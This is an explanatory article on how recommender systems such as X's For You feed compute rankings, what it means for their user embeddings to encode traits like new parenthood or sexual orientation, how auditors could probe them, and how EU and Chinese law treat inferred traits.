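# Can platforms audit what their recommender systems infer about users?

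## How a personalised feed is computed

A recommender system is software that selects the items a service shows each user, such as posts, videos, songs, products or advertisements. In early systems, experts sorted products into categories, users picked the categories they liked, and the software matched products to those choices. The large platforms' systems now estimate how likely each user is to click, like, share or keep watching each candidate item, and put the items with the best estimates near the top of that user's feed.

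To make these estimates, the system holds a numerical representation of each user, learned from that user's past behaviour. None of the numbers is labelled "cyclist" or "recently divorced", although a model that predicts someone's behaviour well may have inferred either. The company that builds and runs the system, its operator, can therefore be unable to say what the numbers reveal about any user. How much the operator could find out depends on where the numbers come from and what the system does with them. The easiest way to see both is to follow one request for a feed.

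The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient case because the company has published much of its code. PPC Land, in *X's algorithm source code drops*, covered the first release, in January 2026, and a promise by X's owner, Elon Musk, to update the code monthly. X (2026) described the May version in a README, the file that explains a code repository, and a second README, *Phoenix*, covers the machine-learning model of that name. On 13 August the company added its production training code and the numbers it uses to rank posts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

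The general approach dates back to at least 2016, when YouTube's engineers published *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. Meta's DLRM, described in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (2019), combined learned lists of numbers representing categories with an ordinary neural network that processed continuous quantities.

### Retrieval: from millions of posts to a shortlist

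A request begins when someone opens the app. X's server first fetches that person's event history, the log of what they have liked, replied to, reposted, watched and so on. It also fetches context, including the accounts and topics they follow, their IP address and the posts they have already received.

Running a large model on every post would take far too long, so the system starts with retrieval, a fast search that narrows millions of posts to a shortlist. Posts from followed accounts come from Thunder, a store that keeps recent posts in memory. Posts from other accounts come mainly from Phoenix, which finds them by comparing embeddings.

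An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one thing. *Supporting Massive DLRM Inference Through Software Defined Memory* (2021) distinguishes user embeddings, which represent facts about users, from item embeddings, which represent facts about the films, articles or posts on offer. Training adjusts both kinds so that comparing them helps to predict behaviour. The comparison is usually a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If a user embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a post at (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and a post at (0.8, −0.6) gets 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the first post is the better match. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. Phoenix scales each embedding to length 1, as in this example, so the dot product depends only on how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

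Phoenix produces the embeddings with two separate networks, a design called two-tower retrieval. The user tower turns the user's features and event history into one embedding, and the candidate tower produces one embedding for each post. Because the candidate tower receives no information about the user, the operator can compute the post embeddings in advance. Each request then needs only one pass through the user tower and a fast search for the posts with the largest dot products. X's public demonstration does this on a small scale. For a user who liked and lingered on three posts, on American football, basketball and ice hockey, it searches about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window and retrieves the top 200.

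"User embedding" can mean two different objects, and an audit would have to specify which one it examines. One is a stored set of numbers, attached to the user's identifier, that persists between visits. The other is the output of the user tower, which combines those stored numbers with recent history and so changes as the person clicks. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through whose author traced the August code with AI assistance, also stresses that recent behaviour directly affects what the system retrieves, but that the system still keeps a persistent representation of the user.

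Before scoring candidate posts, X removes duplicates, posts that are too old, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from muted or blocked accounts or contain muted words.

### Ranking: one probability for each possible response

The ranking model then predicts how the user will respond to each remaining candidate. Because it handles far fewer posts than the previous stage, it can use a much more detailed comparison than a single dot product.

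Phoenix's ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, in which each element of a sequence can draw information from the others. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released as open source. Unlike a chatbot, the small version that X released for download receives posts and authors as identifiers, with no text attached. Each past event combines a post, its author, the action the user took and the part of the product where it happened. The model receives up to 127 such events, along with the user's stored embedding and up to 64 candidates at a time. X's two READMEs give different sizes for this small version (128 numbers per embedding and four layers in one, 256 and two in the other), but *Phoenix* states that the production model is larger.

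The model uses hashing to turn identifiers into embeddings. In the small version, two hash functions each map a user's identifier to a row in a table of a million rows, and the model uses the numbers stored in those rows. Two users can share one row, though they will rarely share both, so finding a particular user's numbers requires hashing their identifier and looking up both rows.

The ranking model scores each candidate post using the user's embedding and history but not the other candidates, which X calls candidate isolation. The predictions for a post therefore don't depend on which others are processed with it, so the server can store and reuse them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for 180 seconds, so a quick refresh can bring back much the same feed.

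For each post, the model estimates the probability that the user will respond in particular ways. X's May README lists fifteen of these responses. Eleven count in a post's favour, including liking it, replying, reposting, sharing, watching the video and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The August code makes about sixty predictions, by the blog's count, including continuous ones such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

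### From predictions to a score

A feed needs a single order, so the system has to reduce all these probabilities to one number per post. X does it with a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

A video's score is the sum, over all actions, of each action's predicted probability multiplied by its weight. Suppose likes and shares are the only actions, and the model predicts a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a share for video A, and 0.06 and 0.03 for video B. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A goes first. If a share has a weight of 5 instead, A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and B scores 0.06 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.21, so B goes first. B overtakes A once a share has more than twice the weight of a like. The operator can therefore reorder a feed by changing the weights while the model's predictions about the viewer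 stay the same, so a change in someone's feed is not by itself evidence that the model has learned something new about them.

Antipov gives these weights from the August release:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
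| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

With these numbers, video B scores higher than video A, by 0.09 to 0.07 if the share is ordinary and by 0.63 to 0.25 if it is a copied link.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. If a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts 0.0234. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like, so without a large weight, reports would barely affect the score. People divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this misreading.

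Operators revise these weights often. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the code that Twitter published in 2023, noted that the company had already changed the file of weights once since its release. The 2026 weights seem to be changing too. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, put the weight for "not interested" at −55.72 and the weight for a like at 0.708 in a release from late in the year. These figures rest on his reading alone.

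### Final ordering

After computing the weighted sum, X lowers the score of each further post by the same author so that one account cannot fill the screen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports multipliers of 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and about 0.34, with a floor of 0.25. These fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of that author's posts already counted. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. It may raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a further step spreads out similar posts.

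According to the blog, the system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. It selects 15 extra because a final round of filtering removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, and keeps only one branch of any conversation. This filtering is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It also uses systems that X has kept private. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the August release left out the Grok-based tools that predict whether a post breaks the rules. Finally, the server inserts advertisements and may rearrange ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

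The feed is therefore an imperfect record of the model's predictions. A post can be missing because the model predicted that the user would ignore it, or because the feed already included three posts by the same author.

### How the model learns

X's staff choose the weights, while a model learns to estimate the probabilities through training. Each time the feed shows someone a post, the server can log what they do next. Each training example pairs that response with what the system had before it (the user's identifier, their history and the post), and the model is trained to predict the response from that information.

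A number called the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a like, the usual choice is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model predicted a 0.10 chance of a like and the user did like the post, the loss is −log(0.10), or about 2.3. If it had predicted 0.50, the loss would have been about 0.7. After each batch of examples, stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model's numbers, including the embeddings, slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that in large commercial models of the DLRM type, the embedding tables hold the vast majority of what the model has learned, and that a model can take up petabytes.

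Suppose people who like a video about mending a puncture also tend to like one about adjusting brakes. Training adjusts the numbers for those videos and their viewers until the model predicts the second like from the first. The training data doesn't need labels showing that both videos are about bicycles or that the viewers own one. A user's embedding is a by-product of this process, and its values end up being those that most help to predict what the user will do.

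A recommender can receive some facts about a person directly. The same 2025 paper gives age as an example of a continuous input to a DLRM and gender as an example of a categorical one, and an operator that supplies either knows it has done so. X fetches followed topics and an IP address with each request, though according to its README, the transformer learns what is relevant to a user from their engagement, without hand-built features. But even when an operator supplies some facts, nobody specifies for the model what a run of likes and skipped videos indicates about the person.

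X trains the production version of Phoenix continuously on live data, and the model it released in May is a snapshot from that process. The numbers that represent a user may change from one week to the next even if the user has not opened the app, because the model keeps training on other users' data.

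## What counts as an inference about a user

It is hard to say what a recommender has inferred from such numbers, partly because "inferred" can mean at least five things. The operator may have stored a label, such as "parent of a newborn", with the user's account. The model may predict an action, such as a 0.3 chance that the user will watch a certain video to the end. The user embedding may encode an attribute, meaning that a suitable classifier could read the attribute from it. The model may use the attribute, meaning that its representation of the attribute changes what it recommends. Or someone at the company may know about the attribute. Any of these can be true while most of the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

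### Five claims about one new parent

Suppose Maya had a baby two weeks ago and has not told anyone, posted about it, or entered it in a form. But she now opens a video app at three in the morning, watches entire clips about settling newborns, and skips the concert videos she used to like.

A recorded label is an entry like "new parent" stored next to Maya's identifier in one of the operator's databases. Searching those databases, including the ones that serve advertisers, would show whether such a label exists. The label could still be wrong, and the ranking model may never use it.

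The model predicts Maya's actions, because it scores every candidate video that reaches it. A log of its outputs would show, say, a high probability that she will finish a pram review, but not why she would finish it. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people finish videos because they enjoy them, because the videos frighten them, or because they want to check whether something is true, and that watch time cannot reliably separate these reasons. He gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. Similarly, a night nurse who looks after newborns could have the same viewing history as Maya and get the same predictions.

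Whether Maya's embedding encodes new parenthood depends on how it compares with other people's. An auditor would need a group of users who had disclosed whether they had a newborn. The auditor would train a probe, a small classifier, on some of their embeddings and test it on the rest. If the probe distinguished new parents from the others much better than chance, the embeddings would encode new parenthood. The probe's result for Maya would still be an estimate, and it might be the same for the night nurse.

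The model can also encode an attribute without using it. It might recommend another sleep video because Maya finished the last one. The model uses new parenthood only if changing its representation of that attribute, and nothing else, would change her feed. One hint would be recommendations that new parents tend to like but that don't resemble anything Maya has watched, such as videos about life insurance. But the model could also make these recommendations from many separate associations between videos, learned from other viewers, without representing parenthood at all. To find out, an auditor would have to change something in the system and see whether the feed changed too.

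Knowledge is something people have, so the evidence for it is in emails, experiment reports, dashboards and records of who looked up which account. An engineer might know that the company's embeddings separate new parents from other users without having looked at Maya's embedding. An analyst who looks up her score has a reason to believe something about her in particular.

Sometimes a company sets out to learn the trait. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) mentions a large US retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them well-timed offers. Because the retailer had chosen to predict pregnancy, its staff knew what the scores meant. A recommender trained only to predict views could treat Maya much as the retailer treated those customers, even though nobody had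 chosen parenthood as a target.

### Sexual orientation suggested by viewing habits

A birth record could confirm that Maya has a child, but no comparable record exists for sexual orientation. Viewing habits can only suggest a person's orientation, and a wrong guess can endanger them as much as a correct one.

Kosinski and colleagues showed how much such habits can suggest. They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, 170 each on average, through an app called myPersonality. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each Like, then compressed each row to 100 numbers with singular-value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table. They used only 30 numbers for sexual orientation because fewer users had disclosed it. They used the trait data only after this compression, to fit a regression that predicted each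 trait from the numbers. In the terms used here, the 100 numbers are a simple user embedding and the regression is a probe.

The study measured accuracy for traits with two values by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For sexual orientation among men, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score for being gay than a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.88 for this comparison and 0.75 for the same comparison among women. It was 0.95 for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.85 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, and 0.60 for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

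A model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be wrong about most of the men it picks out as gay, because only 4.3% of the men in this sample counted as gay. The AUC is neither the share of men classified correctly nor the share of those picked out who are gay. Suppose the researchers had set a cut-off that was right about 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.88 allows if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Among 1,000 men, the model would have picked out 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15% of those it picked out would have been gay. The 30 numbers therefore encode orientation well in the statistical sense, but anyone who used them to label individual men as gay would usually be wrong.

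Fewer than 5% of the users counted as gay had liked explicitly gay pages. The predictions relied mostly on weaker clues from popular pages, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Someone who avoids explicitly gay pages may therefore still reveal their orientation. However, the researchers took orientation from the "Interested in" field on profiles, so they could train and test the model only on people who had filled it in. The model may work less well on people who conceal their orientation, who have the most to lose from being identified.

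An operator could truthfully report that it stores no label for users' sexual orientation and that no employee has ever looked for it, even though its embeddings encode orientation. The model may or may not use that information to make recommendations. A man who has watched several musicals may get more of them because the model has linked one musical to another, whatever his orientation.

Later work has extended these findings to other traits and kinds of data, though without a clear rise in accuracy. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between actual income and income predicted from Likes and status updates. For personality, the 2013 study had found correlations of 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion. A later meta-analysis, summarised in *Applying explainable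 artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found 0.39 and 0.40.

Recommendations can reveal a user's traits. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports 65% accuracy in inferring gender from the lists that a recommender produced for users of a music service. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) tests a similar attack, in which the attacker sees only the films that a system recommended to each user. Such results show that recommendations vary with the trait, but this could happen without the model using the trait, because people who share a trait often share tastes.

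Large language models have made it easier to infer people's traits. Kosinski and colleagues had to fit a separate model for each trait, but anyone can ask a general-purpose language model about any trait. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a language model guessed people's age bracket from the advertisements they had seen and was right 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket. It identified their preferred party 42% of the time. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two language models could reliably identify political alignment even from conversations that were not explicitly about politics.

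### Language and postcode as proxies

A proxy is a recorded fact that stands in for a trait it correlates with. Suppose a man in Leeds sets his app to Polish. His language setting is then a recorded label, and the engineers know the system uses it, but they have no record of his national origin. Language predicts origin well, so a probe would probably find origin in an embedding that reflected the setting.

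If a user sets an app to Polish and this only changes the language of the videos he sees, the model is using the setting as information about language. If he also gets more advertisements for warehouse work or money transfers, the model may be using it as a sign of something else. An auditor could compare his feed with those of Polish-born users who keep the app in English. If they see the warehouse advertisements too, the model is probably inferring something related to origin from the rest of their behaviour. If only people with the Polish setting see them, the model may rely on language alone, although most of the people affected would still be of Polish origin.

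A postcode can stand in for ethnicity or income where neighbourhoods are segregated. Removing it may not change much, because an IP address and a list of followed accounts can carry some of the same information. The engineers might know that the model receives a postcode without knowing what it stands in for, so they could honestly answer "no" when asked whether the model uses ethnicity.

### The argument that a system without labels infers nothing

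Operators can describe their recommender systems in a way that makes it seem misplaced to ask what those systems infer about users. In March 2025 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published an account of its algorithm on a new website, the Safety and Trust Center (TechNode, *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues*, 2025). China's internet regulator had begun a campaign against the misuse of algorithms some months earlier (Feng, *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*). Douyin said that its algorithm barely relies on manual tags for videos or users and only predicts how users will respond (Pandaily, *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive*, 2025). Feng quotes the site as describing a process that finds "correlations between user behaviour and content features, rather than understanding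 the content itself".

Douyin's statement denies that the algorithm understands videos, which is different from denying that it infers anything about viewers. Pandaily went further in its own gloss, assuring readers that the system is a statistical engine and not an observer "peering into your life". Applied to Maya, the full argument would run:

1. To infer something about a person is to form a statement about them, such as "Maya has a newborn".
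2. The system forms no such statements. It stores numbers and calculates the probabilities of actions.
3. Those numbers carry no meaning apart from their effect on the probabilities.
4. Therefore, the system infers nothing about Maya.

Premise 2 is partly a question of fact. The word "barely" allows for exceptions, and a company whose feed needs no labels may still keep some for advertisers. "Maya will probably finish this video" is also a statement about Maya that the system has derived from data, so even if the rest of the argument held, it would show only that the system infers nothing about her traits.

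The usual objection is to premise 3. If a probe can detect new parenthood from Maya's embedding, the embedding carries information about her life, whatever the engineers intended. Kosinski and colleagues' compressed Likes had no trait labels either, yet they encoded sexual orientation and ethnicity. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier findings that user embeddings in modern recommenders can leak private attributes.

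A defender of the argument can answer that Maya's raw viewing history is decodable too. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) lists studies that inferred gender, age and political views from viewing histories and ratings, one of which reached 80% accuracy for gender. Nobody would claim that a list of watched videos infers anything. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, strengthens the point. If T is the trait, H is the history and E is an embedding that the operator calculates from H by a fixed procedure, then

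I(T; E) ≤ I(T; H)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The embedding cannot hold more evidence about Maya's baby than the history it came from. If decodability were enough for inference, a pile of shopping receipts would be making inferences.

This answer holds if the only evidence is that a trait can be decoded, but it overlooks how training can make the trait easier to decode. One new parent might watch pram reviews, another lullabies and a third videos about breastfeeding. Their raw histories may have no video in common, but if all three respond to new videos in similar ways, training tends to give them similar embeddings. A simple probe might then learn to identify new parents from a few dozen examples, while a classifier working from raw histories would need thousands. An auditor can check this by training the same kind of probe on the embeddings and on the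 raw histories. If the probe does much better on the embeddings, the model has already made part of the inference. Otherwise, the probe has shown only that the trait can be predicted from what people watch.

The lack of a recorded label therefore does not show that a platform has inferred nothing, because a label is only one kind of inference. But critics also claim too much when they treat a successful probe as proof that the recommender itself inferred Maya's parenthood. The case for that is strong when the trait is much easier to read from her embedding than from her history and the model also uses it. Her privacy is at risk even without that evidence, because anyone who obtained the embeddings, along with disclosures of the trait from enough other users, could train a probe and apply it to her.

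### Inferred traits in European law

European law sets a lower bar because of that risk. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The prohibition covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has established in two judgments that the prohibition extends to traits that someone could deduce.

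The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. The court held that publishing data that could reveal someone's sexual orientation in this way counts as processing sensitive data.

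The second case, C-252/21, arose from the German competition authority's action against Meta, which collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. In its 2023 judgment, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies if the data can reveal sensitive information, even if that information is incorrect or the operator was not looking for it. If an operator collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Meta's data revealed such information.

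Under this test, an operator cannot defend itself by showing that it stores no label, that its model does not use the trait, or that no employee knows about it. The test is closest to the idea of an encoded attribute, but it also covers raw viewing history. That breadth weakened the reply to the "no labels" argument, because the question there was whether the model had inferred anything. It is not a problem here, because the court had to decide which data need protection.

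Neither case concerned a user embedding, and neither judgment specifies how reliable a deduction has to be. A partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, a liking for Britney Spears is weak evidence of it, and a postcode may be weak evidence of ethnicity. The judgments give an auditor who measures an AUC of 0.88 no threshold to compare it with. Maya's case is also uncertain. Parenthood is not on the Article 9 list, but the GDPR's concept of health data includes a person's past health and the care they have received, so a history that reveals a recent birth arguably qualifies as health data.

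The EU may soon change its rules on processing sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and several other digital laws in one package, which Rijo (2026) outlines in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, describes a new exception that would allow the processing of sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with safeguards that the member states have added. It mentions no change to which data count as sensitive. If the final law follows that outline, the court's broad test would still apply, but operators would have another way to process data that meets it. Whether a recommender could rely on the exception would depend on its final wording.

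It is also disputed whether an embedding stored under a user ID would still be personal data. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), explains that the member states would keep the current definition and clarify that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. On that reading, an operator that can link an embedding to a user's account still holds personal data. But the privacy group noyb warns that user IDs and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position in late October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin only once it had.

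### China's rule on user tags

China's rules focus on recorded labels. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) took effect on 1 March 2022. They require services to let users choose or delete the tags used for recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Services must also offer a convenient way to turn such recommendations off.

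The right to delete tags presupposes that a system has tags, and some do. BestHub's *Inside ByteDance's Recommendation Engine*, a second-hand summary of an older system at Douyin's parent company, describes tags for interests, topics, gender and age. According to the summary, the company inferred some of the demographic tags from how people used their devices. Diantao, a live-shopping app, states in its notice, *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明* ("Explanation of Diantao's algorithm principles and information processing"), that its models predict the preferences of groups of users and that it uses these predictions to choose advertisements.

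In a system like the one Douyin described in 2025, deleting tags may achieve very little. Maya could remove every tag from her account and still get videos about newborns, because the model would still have her viewing history and her embedding.

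## Why a recommendation model is hard for its own operator to read

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. The company may keep it secret. The people it affects may lack the training to understand code. A machine-learning model may also be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

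A recommendation model is hard for its own operator to read only because of its size and form. When X released its code in January 2026, it left out the trained parameters (the numbers a model learns) and the training data, as PPC Land noted, so outsiders could not run the model. X has both, and its engineers understand the code. A lawyer at X may lack both access and training, but the company can give her access and an engineer to work with. But no one X could hire would be able to tell that Maya, the new parent, has a baby just by glancing at her embedding.

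### Coordinates with no fixed meaning

An engineer who looks up Maya's embedding finds a row of numbers. The individual numbers may not measure anything in particular, because many different sets of numbers produce exactly the same recommendations.

Suppose a user embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a cycling post is at (0.6, 0.8) and a cookery post is at (0.8, −0.6). Rotating all three by about 37 degrees moves each point (x, y) to (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y).

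| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| User | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Cycling post | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Cookery post | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Dot product of user and cycling post | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Dot product of user and cookery post | 0.28 | 0.28 |

After the rotation, the user's first number looks like a score for cookery and the second like a score for cycling. Before it, each number mixes the two. But the dot products are the same, so both versions retrieve the same posts. Training rewards only good predictions and therefore has no reason to prefer the version that a person could read. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If Q is a rotation matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and

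(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v

The argument applies exactly to retrieval by dot product. A ranking model is more complicated, because some of its layers process each number separately. But if the model first multiplies the embedding by a learned matrix, that matrix can be adjusted to cancel the rotation, leaving every prediction unchanged. However, some training methods adjust each coordinate separately, which can favour certain axes. So a coordinate may happen to mean something, but an engineer can't assume that it does.

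A probe can find the same information after a rotation, because it can look for a direction in the embeddings instead of a single column. The direction towards the cycling post rotates with everything else, so the user stays just as close to it. However, a probe trained before the rotation would give wrong answers after it. Retraining the model from scratch may orient the embeddings differently, and the operator would then have to retrain its probes. Networks can also store more features than they have coordinates by using overlapping directions for them, which researchers call superposition.

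### Trillions of parameters, some of them shared

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a Meta recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters. Meta's older models had stopped improving at about 200 billion. The paper calls the new model a generative recommender because it learns to predict how a user's history will continue, much as a language model does with text.

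Embedding tables account for most of the parameters in large recommenders. Zhai and colleagues give the example of 10 billion identifiers with 512 numbers each, or 5.12 trillion numbers in total. Storing these and the extra values needed for training takes 60 terabytes. The transformer that processes the embeddings can be far smaller. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter encoder and the deployment of a 126-million-parameter version on a music service, where it could process histories of 8,192 events.

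Examining one user is easier than these totals suggest. If Maya's history held 8,192 events and each had a 512-number embedding, her feed would draw on about 4.2 million of those numbers, plus the network's parameters. A person still couldn't read that many unlabelled numbers, but a computer can process them quickly.

A single user is harder to examine when several identifiers share an entry in a table. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system built by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. One of ByteDance's production models had about 1,000 embedding tables, with room for 2⁴⁸ identifiers (about 281 trillion). To save memory, an earlier design replaced one huge table with two smaller ones of 2²⁴ rows each (about 17 million). It calculated an identifier's embedding by adding one row from each table, so different identifiers could share a row.

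X's small released model similarly adds up the rows that its hash functions pick out for a user, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale. *Hash-based embeddings*, a guide to the code, also lists two hash functions each for posts and authors.

Suppose a service assigned each of its 500 million users two of a million rows. About 1,000 people would share each row, so Maya would share her two rows with roughly 2,000 strangers, whose clicks would change her numbers. The sum of her rows could still distinguish her from nearly everyone, but the operator could not delete either row without changing the embeddings of everyone else who used it.

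ByteDance abandoned shared rows because they made predictions worse. In a test on public film ratings, accuracy fell even though only 7.7% of user identifiers and 2.9% of film identifiers collided. Monolith gives each identifier its own row once the identifier has appeared often enough, and deletes the row after a period of inactivity. A new or long-absent user may therefore have no stored embedding to examine.

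### A model that keeps changing

Monolith also shows how quickly a model can change. While people use the service, one set of servers trains on their latest responses and another produces recommendations. Every few minutes, the training servers send over the embeddings that have changed. They send the other parameters, which change more slowly, about once a day. The live model therefore combines embeddings that are minutes old with a network that may be a day old. An auditor trying to reproduce the feed Maya saw at 3:10 a.m. would need both parts as they stood at that moment.

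Operators have a commercial reason to accept a model that keeps changing. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training raised the AUC by 14% to 18% compared with batch training, depending on the day. The exact time between updates mattered less. In a simulation on public advertising data, updating every half hour instead of every five hours raised the AUC only from 0.7966 to 0.7980.

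ByteDance saves a complete snapshot of the training servers every day, which an auditor could study. Liu and colleagues found that daily snapshots were enough to recover from failures with almost no loss of quality. In their example, however, a failure affects one server in a thousand, so nearly all of the model is still current, and the result doesn't show that a day-old model is nearly as good as the current one. Average accuracy could also stay the same while Maya's embedding changed a great deal, for instance in the week she came home from hospital. A snapshot is therefore good evidence about what the model encoded across its users that day, but weaker evidence about one person a week later.

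Operators also replace whole designs, so they cannot assume that a finding about one design holds for the next. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes how a video platform that reaches billions of people a day replaced the 2024 design with a model that its developers believed was the largest the platform had tested. *TriGen* (2026) reports that an e-commerce platform replaced one generative recommender with another in July 2026.

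### Many models behind one feed

Even at a single moment, the recommender is more than one model. The music service's transformer produces a number that other ranking models use as an input. An engineer working on one of those models can see that this input affects the ranking, but has to examine the transformer to find out what the number reflects. If another team runs the transformer, it is possible that no one has traced the whole path from a user's behaviour to their feed.

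Hundreds of people built Meta's older ranking models over several years, according to Zhai and colleagues. Retrieval also drew on several sources. Adding a new retrieval model to the existing sources raised the main measure of engagement by 6.2%, compared with 5.1% when the new model replaced the main existing source. The old source was apparently still contributing something, but these figures don't show what it had learned about users that the new model had not.

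This division of work makes it hard to say what a company knows. One team may have tested its embeddings and found that they encode users' age, while another team uses those embeddings without knowing about the test. Facebook has had trouble tracing even ordinary user data through its systems.

### Learning from its own recommendations

A recommender learns from what people do with the items it has shown them, which makes its training data hard to interpret. Suppose Maya finishes half of the baby videos and half of the concert videos she is shown. If the app shows her ten of each, she finishes five of each. If it shows her 18 baby videos and two concert videos, she finishes nine and one. Her history then contains nine times as many finished baby videos as finished concert videos, even though she likes the two kinds equally.

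A model could correct for this if its input included the videos she skipped, since she still finishes half of each kind. But it would be estimating her interest in concerts from two examples. Some designs also rely on the counts themselves. Zhai and colleagues changed how their transformer combines past events so that it preserves the number of events related to a candidate item, because that number strongly indicates how much the user likes such items. But the number also depends on how many such items the feed has offered.

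Stanford HAI's *Your For You algorithm disagrees with you* describes the result on X, where the system treats engagement as a sign of interest and shows people more of what they engage with. In Monolith, a user's response can affect the live model within minutes. If the operator later finds a strong "new parent" pattern in Maya's data, the pattern may partly reflect her life and partly the effect of the system's earlier predictions. The operator can't separate the two by analysing the same logs further if the feed has stopped showing her concerts. It would have to show her some anyway, or compare her with similar users in a holdout experiment, in which a randomly chosen group does not get the personalised system.

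### What changes without hand-built features

A hand-built feature is an input that engineers have designed and named. Zhai and colleagues give the example of how often a user has clicked on items about a given topic. If Maya's value for parenting videos were 0.4, any engineer could tell what the number meant. X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (simple rules written by people). Meta's generative recommender also dropped calculated click rates and counts, and relies instead on the sequence of events. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that other companies have followed, including Meituan, whose MTGR model builds on Meta's design.

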